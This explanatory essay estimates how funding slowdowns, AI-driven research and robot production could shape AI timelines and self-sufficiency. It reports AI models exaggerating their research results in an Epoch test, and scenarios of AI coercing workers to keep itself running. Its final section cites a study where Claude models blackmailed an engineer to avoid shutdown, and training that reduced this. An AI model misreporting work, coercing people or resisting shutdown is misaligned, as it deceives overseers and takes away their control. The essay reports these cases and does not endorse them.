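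Electricity and chip factories set limits at about the same time. According to an Epoch AI analysis that the essay cites, developers could train a model by 2030 with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. Going much further would take more than 40% of America's electricity. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reaches the same conclusion as Kokotajlo, that developers will either build such AI by about 2030 or see progress slow significantly.

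Investors' caution could bring the slowdown forward. Epoch AI expects them to increase spending in steps, waiting to see what each step earns before funding the next. Every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing results, so the steps get slower. If OpenAI's stock of computing kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars in about 2030, but longer waits would push that back to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that construction can go faster. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the usual one to two years.

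Forecasters disagree about how sharp the slowdown would be. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that unless AI is a transformative commercial success, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Matching the increase of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, assumed a milder slowdown. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, the scenario's model has compute growing 2.35-fold a year after 2028 and algorithms improving 1.5-fold, so effective compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the four years of progress in the worked example would take about seven and a half years even without an AI winter.

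This kind of slowdown is not an AI winter, because funding would plateau at an enormously high level. But it makes the next few years unusually valuable to developers. *Comments on AI 2027* argued that if AI is not quite able to automate programming before the money runs short, the next stage might not come until the mid-2030s. One of the forecasters was very sceptical that missing by a single year would matter so much. But if the argument is right, even a brief collapse in 2027 could cause a long delay.

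### What would keep AI advancing

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents of computing per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The figure of 13 doesn't belong in the delay calculation. In the worked example, better chips and algorithms together reduce costs by a factor of only 4.2 a year. The figure of 13 measures how fast developers make an existing ability cheaper, which they do partly by using big, expensive models to train small ones. Without money for new big models, they would have less to copy. The figure is useful for estimating how widely today's AI could spread during a winter. If costs kept falling at that rate, work that costs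 $1,000 when the winter begins would cost about $6 two years later.

A crash also could not take away the open-weight models that companies have already released. Their developers publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download these models and run them without the developer's help. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If OpenAI and Anthropic both shut down, users would therefore lose less than a year of progress.

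If funding collapsed, the developers of open models might not keep improving them at the same speed. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Followers who are good at copying would stay close behind the leader, so a small gap is little evidence of how fast they could advance on their own.

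Governments could replace some of the lost money. A government that sees AI as a military necessity would not stop developing it because investors had lost money, and might treat a rival's crash as an opportunity. China set up a national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024, and the European Union has promised €20 billion for large AI data centres. But these sums are small compared with private spending, since the big four American companies spend $47 billion about every three weeks. Governments would have to increase their AI budgets many times over to maintain the present pace, and would have to do so during a recession if Krugman is right about the effects of a crash. State funding is much more likely to keep the best researchers employed than to pay for the next hundredfold increase in computing.

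### AI that does AI research

In an AI winter, companies would lay off researchers but keep their data centres running. If AI running in those data centres could do the laid-off researchers' work, development would depend much less on investors.

According to 80,000 Hours, a lot depends on how much algorithms improve when research effort on them doubles and the number of chips stays the same. If they become at least twice as good, developers can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which doubles the research effort again. Progress could then continue for some time without new hardware. Estimates based on past research don't settle whether algorithms would improve that much, but 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance of a self-sustaining loop. Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, estimated in 2025 that such a loop would most likely compress three years of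 progress into one, and could compress as many as ten.

Experiments are the main obstacle, because AI systems doing research need computing to test their ideas, just as people do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a calculation that resembles a winter. It starts after AI has taken over all AI research and holds computing fixed, so that only the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, can improve. With the forecasters' middle estimates, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so gains come more and more slowly. In 38% of their simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so research keeps accelerating with no new chips. The forecasters describe many of the values they used as intuitive guesses.

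#### How much research AI does now

AI had not reached that point in the autumn of 2026. In the Epoch AI test mentioned earlier, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a human-designed training method, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%. Both could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both wrote reports that exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but unlike the first two, they already had information about the human method.

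AI nonetheless speeds up research that people direct. Evaluators at METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. An earlier estimate, cited by 80,000 Hours, was that AI made researchers at the leading companies only 3–30% more productive. Both findings from this autumn can be right, because an AI that rarely has a good new idea can still write the code for many of the researchers' ideas.

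METR's report persuaded several forecasters that AI will take over its own development very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, collects their reactions. Everyone at the AI Futures Project who made a forecast now thinks AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland, one of the group, had previously expected it around 2030. The group's forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Zvi is more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

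If they are right, an AI winter might come too late to matter. Investors who cut funding in January 2027 would not reduce the supply of computing power until 2028 or 2029, after AI had learned to improve itself.

These forecasts change a lot. By December 2025 the same group had moved its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. As recently as July, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. In data published by OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completes inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

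Recent history favours forecasters who expect fast progress, but not conclusively. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions were fairly accurate if "six months" was read as six to eighteen months. By that rule, a forecast that AI will replace AI researchers within a year is worth taking seriously, but it might take three years to come true.

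### The delay from three sizes of collapse

The delay from a winter can be estimated in the same way as in the worked example:

Delay = W − ln G ÷ ln 10.5

W is the length of the winter in years, and G is the factor by which effective compute grows during it. The formula assumes that effective compute would otherwise have grown 10.5-fold a year and returns to that rate afterwards. If spending halves and stays there for five years, while chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, G is 0.5 × 1.4⁵ × 2⁵, or about 86. At the usual 10.5-fold rate, that much growth takes 1.9 years, so the five-year winter delays AI by 3.1 years.

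| Collapse | Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithms | Length | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Falls by a quarter, then flat | 1.4 times a year | 2–3 times a year | 2 years | About 1 year |
| Severe | Halves, then flat | 1.4 times a year | 1.5–2.5 times a year | 5 years | 2.6–3.7 years |
| Worldwide, including states | Falls by 80%, then flat | 1.2 times a year | 1.2–2 times a year | 10 years | 7–9 years |

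The lengths and rates are guesses, and the length matters most. Both earlier winters lasted roughly six or seven years by the usual dating, so ten years of worldwide funding cuts would be unprecedented. It would also require China and the United States to lose interest at the same time.

The estimate for a severe collapse still holds if the boom would have slowed anyway. The delay would be 2.6 to 3.3 years if effective compute would otherwise have grown only 3.5-fold a year, as *AI 2027* assumed for the years after 2028, and algorithms improved 1.25- to 1.5-fold a year during the winter.

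AI that does research could shorten the delay considerably. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improved ninefold a year, and the winter did not slow this, a severe collapse would delay AI progress by about a year and a half. If AI took over its own development before the money ran out, the collapse might cause no delay.

The delay could also be longer than the table shows. Researchers who left the field might not return, and investors who had lost fortunes might be slow to fund budgets that triple every year. Growth would then resume below its old rate. But if developers quickly used the cheap chips and ideas that had accumulated in the meantime, growth could resume above its old rate and make up part of the delay.

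These delays are mostly shorter than the ten years assumed in the earlier survival example. If people used the time equally well, a mild collapse would raise the chance of survival from 80% to about 81%, a severe one to between 82% and 83%, and a worldwide one to about 86%.

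## How soon robots could maintain and reproduce themselves

A funding winter might delay AI research by a few years, but self-sufficient AI would also need machines to do the physical work people do now.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how soon this could change. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they ask whether AI systems could keep their machines running and build more of them if a plague killed everybody. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will be possible within twenty. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

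### Minds, hands and spare parts

Humanoid robots can already walk, dance and pick things up, but they do little useful work. Cotra suspects the main reason is poor software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee agrees that AI may be clever enough within ten years, but he expects good robot bodies to be scarce.

The history of remote control gives Cotra some support. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and now also use similar machines to build undersea structures and perform surgery. A machine with a competent operator can therefore do skilled work. But these machines are expensive and technicians maintain them, so they are weaker evidence that a robot could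 work cheaply for years on its own.

Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough. To pick up something fragile, a robot has to apply exactly the right force, and a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum, makes the fullest case against rapid progress. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) says that researchers have worked on robot hands for more than 65 years, yet most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for factories.

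Brooks also doubts that the usual way of training humanoids will solve the problem. Companies such as Tesla and Figure film people doing tasks and train robots to copy the movements, but film doesn't record how hard the fingers press. Brooks thinks AI learned to transcribe speech from recordings because engineers first processed the sound to keep what human listeners need, and that nobody has a comparable way to capture touch. Copying works for folding towels, where precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

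However, robots might not need a human sense of touch. Self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes, and a robot hand could similarly combine several kinds of sensor. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with two-pronged hooks that have no sense of touch, although the wearer does feel the pull of the cable that works the hook, which a robot can't learn from video. Factories could also mount tools directly on robot arms, and Lee accepts that clumsy robots could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

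Brooks mainly disputes the idea that humanoids will soon take over human jobs in unchanged workplaces. That is a stricter standard than self-sufficiency requires, because AI that could redesign workplaces would not need hands as good as a person's. But it would have to rebuild many mines, factories and power plants.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes to see them by 2040. No robot had yet shown that it could reliably help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. His essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August, estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was more optimistic in March 2025, when he said useful humanoids were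 "a few years" away, according to Scientific American. Both men have commercial interests in the matter, since Nvidia supplies chips to robot makers and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

Even a robot with perfect hands might cost too much to keep running. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals from cuts. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

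Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on university campuses. When he first reported on them, about six years before the debate, they worked well and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs, reliability and low profits. Delivery robots are weak evidence about chip factories, where profits are far larger, but they show that a working robot can spread slowly even when there is no obvious technical obstacle.

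### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no textbook contains.

Cotra answers that companies could train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, because they would profit from automating the work. She adds that future AI might be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

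Toyota's wheeled robot ELEY is a small example of the first approach. It learns by copying workers, and Toyota plans to share what its robots learn among plants in different countries, according to Минфин's *400 тысяч роботов на заводах Toyota* (2026). But ELEY needed about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks to learn to fold T-shirts. A fault that occurs once a month in a chip factory would take 125 years to provide as many examples. Copying could therefore cover routine work, but Cotra's forecast depends much more on AI that can work out unfamiliar repairs on its own.

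They also disagree about the incentive. Lee thinks chip factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, so replacing the remaining staff might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, and a shortage of experienced staff makes it hard to expand in the United States. Recent robot orders give Cotra's view some support. American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that American and Canadian makers of semiconductors, electronics and photonics ordered 97.6% more robots in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That figure covers much more than chip factories, and it doesn't show whether the robots replaced skilled people.

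### The last few workers

Much of the work that supports AI happens far from any factory, such as cutting timber, climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire someone for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

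Services that look fully automatic often still depend on people. Brooks notes that Waymo's driverless taxis have remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, and gig workers who come to shut doors passengers left open. A delivery robot needs someone to load it, a customer to unload it and an operator who can take over.

Cotra thinks AI could become dangerous before it could do without people entirely. She imagines unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. If the AI needed only a few thousand of them, it could find enough by coercion or by recruiting volunteers. Lee agrees that AI could run a society like this a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. But he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse.

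Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain AI today. If the number is 30 million, machines could take over 99% of the work and AI would still need 300,000 people. Getting down to 3,000 would require machines to do 99.99%, so Cotra's milestone lies well within the last 1% of the work, which Lee expects companies to leave to people.

### Robots in late 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very fast from a small base. They exceeded 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). About 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year.

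Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half of the year. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone. American companies ship far fewer. Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

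Robot prices have already reached the level that many forecasts of a robot boom assume. Humanoid makers earned about $440 million from roughly 18,000 robots in 2025, or about $24,000 per robot (CGTN, 2026). Unitree's child-sized G1 sells for about $13,500, and the Chinese company PrimeBOT sells personal robots from about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. These are mostly small machines for companionship, research or shows, so their prices are weak evidence of what a robot able to do a miner's job would cost.

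#### What the robots do

More than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode gives a combined share of more than 70% for industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" may include robots that perform or greet customers. In early December, Counterpoint said factory and warehouse work was still at the proof-of-concept stage. Most of the third quarter's growth came from places such as theme parks, one of which expects to have about 1,000 robots from the market leader, AgiBot, by the end of the year.

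Some humanoids already work on production lines. *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports AgiBot's claim that its robots sort good products from faulty ones without errors. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks. If that holds for other jobs, once a robot has learned a task, companies could quickly repeat it in many factories. However, these figures come from AgiBot itself, and sorting products on a line is much easier than repairing the line.

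Conventional robots are still far more important to industry. Toyota thinks it may need around 400,000 robots from 2028, at a cost of about $6.4 billion a year, but most would be ordinary industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). This supports Lee's expectation that companies will prefer specialised robots and keep people working beside them.

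#### Software, and robots that build robots

Robot makers are developing foundation models, large AI models that can serve many robots and tasks. One common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers are starting to combine these with world models, which predict what will happen next, so that robots can handle longer tasks and learn new ones from few examples. Counterpoint thinks this could bring a breakthrough, but it gives no success rates. Binder notes that robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

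Robots do not yet reproduce themselves in any serious sense. Tesla and Figure plan to use robots on the production lines that make their humanoids, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Even if they succeed, people will still make most of the motors, chips and metal.

AgiBot's growth shows how much people can expand robot production without self-reproducing machines. Its total output doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 robots within three months in early 2026 (Liao, *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*) and reached 20,000 by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The second doubling took about twice as long as the first, which is a reason not to project growth from the fastest months far into the future.

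### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all the work of making robots, each new batch would add to the workforce that makes the next. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives each of them advice while reorganising whole factories and supply chains. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

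- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double most workers' output.
- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better management might triple output again.
- People who lost office jobs to AI could move into manual work, which might double the workforce.

These give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to ten. The factor of three seems too high. Some of the best firms are ahead because they have better machines or more valuable products, and AI could not give every other firm those advantages just by advising its managers.

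In the second stage, robots replace human workers. They don't have to look like people, and no single robot has to copy itself. A network of factories could make parts for machines that make other machines, until the network had reproduced itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology takes over, because small things can usually reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

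Cotra also takes the nanotechnology route seriously. Superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that led straight to tiny, partly biological machines, without needing humanoid robots. Lee thinks enough clever AI would probably find a way to do without people, but might need a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

#### Why the first doubling might take a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first robot doubling time in two ways, assuming present-day machinery and plenty of AI to control it.

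Davidson and Hadshar first estimate how quickly factories could produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). They then suppose that tireless, superhuman AI would make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

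The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But expanding production at that speed would also require building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it because they assume that human mental work makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do that work almost for free.

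Neither calculation settles whether the doubling time would be one year or two, because each reaches one year only after a rough guess about what AI would save. Davidson and Hadshar end one discussion with a first doubling time of "a few years", though their main estimate is about one year. They also note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years, while the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

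### Binder's estimate from the whole economy

Binder reaches a similar figure by counting what each industry needs from the others. A robot factory can double its output only if the steelworks and power stations that supply it grow too. The US government's input-output tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and related tables record each industry's buildings and equipment.

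*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from Binder's 2026 series on the subject, asks how fast such an economy could grow if it turned everything it made into more capacity. In simplified form, the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Binder finds the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together.

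For example, suppose an economy has one industry, and each dollar of output uses 45 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, which leaves 45 cents for growth. If producing a dollar of output each year takes 60 cents of capital, capital and output can grow at 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 11 months.

For the real tables, Binder adds the cost of replacing workers with $30,000 robots and computing. If factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, the growth rate would be 0.79 a year, a doubling time of about 11 months. After Binder allows for poorer ores, the replacement of fossil fuels, and the time needed to install equipment and put up buildings, the rate falls to 0.59 and the doubling time rises to 14 months. Running factories nonstop could cut the doubling time to nine months.

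Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra machines are of little use without extra workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Robots would remove the need for extra workers, even if nobody invented anything else.

Binder and Forethought get similar answers partly because both compare what American industry produces with the capital it uses. Davidson and Hadshar also thank Binder for suggesting their first method. The two results therefore don't independently confirm each other. But Binder's work answers an obvious objection to the Forethought calculation, that it left out the mines, power stations and transport that factories depend on.

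Some estimates are faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives a doubling time of four to eight months if industry also changes its methods, for instance by putting up cheap buildings that don't last. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* suggests about a month, because factories can already double their own kind of capital in a few weeks or months. A month is probably too short for a whole economy, since power stations and buildings take much longer to make up for the resources used to build them.

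All of these are estimates of what would happen after AI could do people's work. Binder assumes that such AI exists, but wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to it. A commenter who shared a Forethought interview with Binder said the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

### What could slow the robots down

*Raw materials* look like a fairly small obstacle. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, so miners must dig up and crush far more rock for each tonne of metal. But mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder calculates that realistic increases in the cost of metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

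Energy is a more serious limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calls energy production the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, Binder's doubling time is closer to two years than one.

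The robots themselves would use little power. Binder assumes about one kilowatt each, so 100 million would use 100 gigawatts, roughly 3% of the world's electricity. Most of the demand would come from smelting metal, making chemicals and running data centres.

*Chip factories* drew the sharpest objection from readers of Binder's series, one of whom doubted that any amount of money could quickly expand such a complicated industry. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital the economy needs, so companies could start more factories early to make up for long construction times. This reply answers the worry about cost but not Lee's worry about knowledge, because input-output tables record what a chip factory spends on machines but not how long a new workforce takes to learn to use them. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to mass-produce, which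 would help if they were good enough for robots.

*Regulation* could stop construction in one place, but Binder expects construction to move elsewhere, because countries that allowed robots would soon be richer and better armed. According to Forethought's summary of the interview, Binder argued that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. Binder also considers a few years of slow adoption trivial, because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a five-year delay would use up a quarter of the twenty years in question here.

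*Demand* might run out if robots only made things for people. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, but a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings. Once that demand was met, growth would need another motive, such as an arms race or an AI with goals of its own. Consumption would also slow growth before then. If people consumed half of the output, the economy in Binder's model would double every 20 months instead of every 12.

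Finally, there may be tasks that robots can't do. Binder argues that this would barely matter at first. If people had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This is a good reason to think the last 5% of tasks wouldn't prevent rapid growth, but an economy that still needs people for those tasks is not self-sufficient, however large it becomes. Binder could therefore be right about the industrial explosion even if Lee is right that AI will depend on people for decades.

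### How many doublings fit into twenty years

Cotra spoke of factories making about 10,000 humanoids a year, and Lee thinks self-sufficiency might take at least 100 million robots. The number of doublings between those figures is

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 13.3

This takes 13 years if the number of robots doubles every year, 27 if it doubles every two years, and 80 at the recent rate of one doubling every six years. To fit into twenty years, each doubling can take no more than a year and a half on average. The twenty-year claim is therefore physically possible if the disputed doubling time is one year, but not if it is two, unless robots start from a larger number, fewer are enough, or growth speeds up.

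The starting number is already larger. If Counterpoint's forecast is right, shipments in 2025 and 2026 will bring the total to about 70,000 humanoids by the end of this year. The table shows how much the result changes with this larger starting number and with the number of robots needed.

| Growth in the number of robots | Doublings | One year each | Two years each | Six years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
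| 10,000 to 100 million | 13.3 | 13 years | 27 years | 80 years |
| 70,000 to 10 million | 7.2 | 7 years | 14 years | 43 years |
| 70,000 to 100 million | 10.5 | 10 years | 21 years | 63 years |
| 70,000 to 1 billion | 13.8 | 14 years | 28 years | 83 years |

The disagreement over shipments hardly affects these results, because twice as many humanoids as Counterpoint estimates would save only one doubling. Lee's objection is more serious, because robots that dance in theme parks can't maintain a power station, however many there are. If useful robots arrive only after ten years and their numbers start from 10,000, each doubling must take at most nine months to meet the twenty-year deadline.

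Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling took a year, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. All 13.3 doublings would take less than six years. Even if the first took two years, all 13.3 would take about eleven, which is still within twenty years. The figure of three is based on the economy as a whole, because Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots.

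Wear slows this growth. Suppose that 100 robots can build another 100 in a year, but each lasts only two years, so about half of the original robots fail during that year. The number grows from 100 to 150, which means a doubling takes 1.7 years and 13.3 doublings take 23 years. If robots lasted only a year, their number would never grow. The wear Lee describes, with elbow motors that grind down after a week, therefore matters as much as the speed of the production line.

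People can build the robots needed for the early doublings. They already make roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, and a humanoid uses similar parts. Analysts at IDC (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, about ten times this year's shipments, which means annual shipments would double roughly every 14 months. If that pace continued, the total number shipped would pass 100 million in 2038. At $30,000 each, 100 million robots would cost $3 trillion, or about four years of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at their 2026 rate.

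Binder expects an even faster start once AI can do human work. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery, and robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity supply would grow more slowly, doubling in about four years and again in another two, so factories could have plenty of robots before there were enough power stations to run them all.

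On these figures, twenty years is enough time to build the robots if people want them. Whether robots could run industry without people by about 2046 therefore depends first on when they become capable and durable enough to be worth mass-producing. If Brooks is right that dexterous hands will arrive between 2030 and 2040, that would leave 6 to 16 years. Starting from nothing in 2040 would probably be too late, but if companies had already built millions of clumsy robots by then, they could fit them with better hands.

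### What to watch by the end of 2029

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Both would track the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. They disagree about specialised robots. Cotra would count any automation of mines, power plants and chip factories as progress, while Lee thinks rapid progress with few humanoids would suggest that people will remain essential. The thresholds below are illustrative.

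| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments | Over 500,000 a year, mostly for factories and warehouses | Under 200,000 a year, or mostly for shows, research and greeting customers |
| Durability | Robots work full shifts for a year between major repairs | Technicians must repair them every few weeks |
| Hands | Factories routinely use jointed fingers, or clumsy robots do most jobs anyway | Robots still can't do many simple jobs without a person beside them |
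| Learning | Robots master unfamiliar tasks from a few examples | Each new task still takes hundreds of demonstrations |
| Chip factories | New plants open quickly with few experienced staff | New plants still wait for specialists from Taiwan |
| Robot factories | Robots do most of the assembly and repair | People still do most of it |

Cotra would most like to see a count, repeated over the years, of the people needed to keep AI running, from miners to chip engineers. If robot shipments soared but that number stayed in the tens of millions, the new robots would be making human workers more productive without making AI less dependent on those workers.

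## Whether AI that arrives later would be safer

An AI winter that delayed powerful AI from 2030 to 2040 would make it less dangerous by giving researchers ten more years to work on alignment. It would also make it more dangerous, because robots would have had ten more years to spread and AI would probably depend on fewer people. Ten years is a generous assumption, since only a worldwide collapse that included governments would delay AI for nearly that long. A winter could also change how suddenly AI improves once funding returns, and which companies and countries develop it.

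### What a year of alignment research achieves

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk", provided that developers used the time to advance alignment. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. Both could be right, because a fall from 20% to 10%, for example, would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe without making it very small.

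Neither gives a yearly figure, but researchers can measure progress on particular kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put older Claude models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more examples lowered it to about 1%.

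Conversations in which the AI faces no temptation worked just as well with about 1/28 as much text. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

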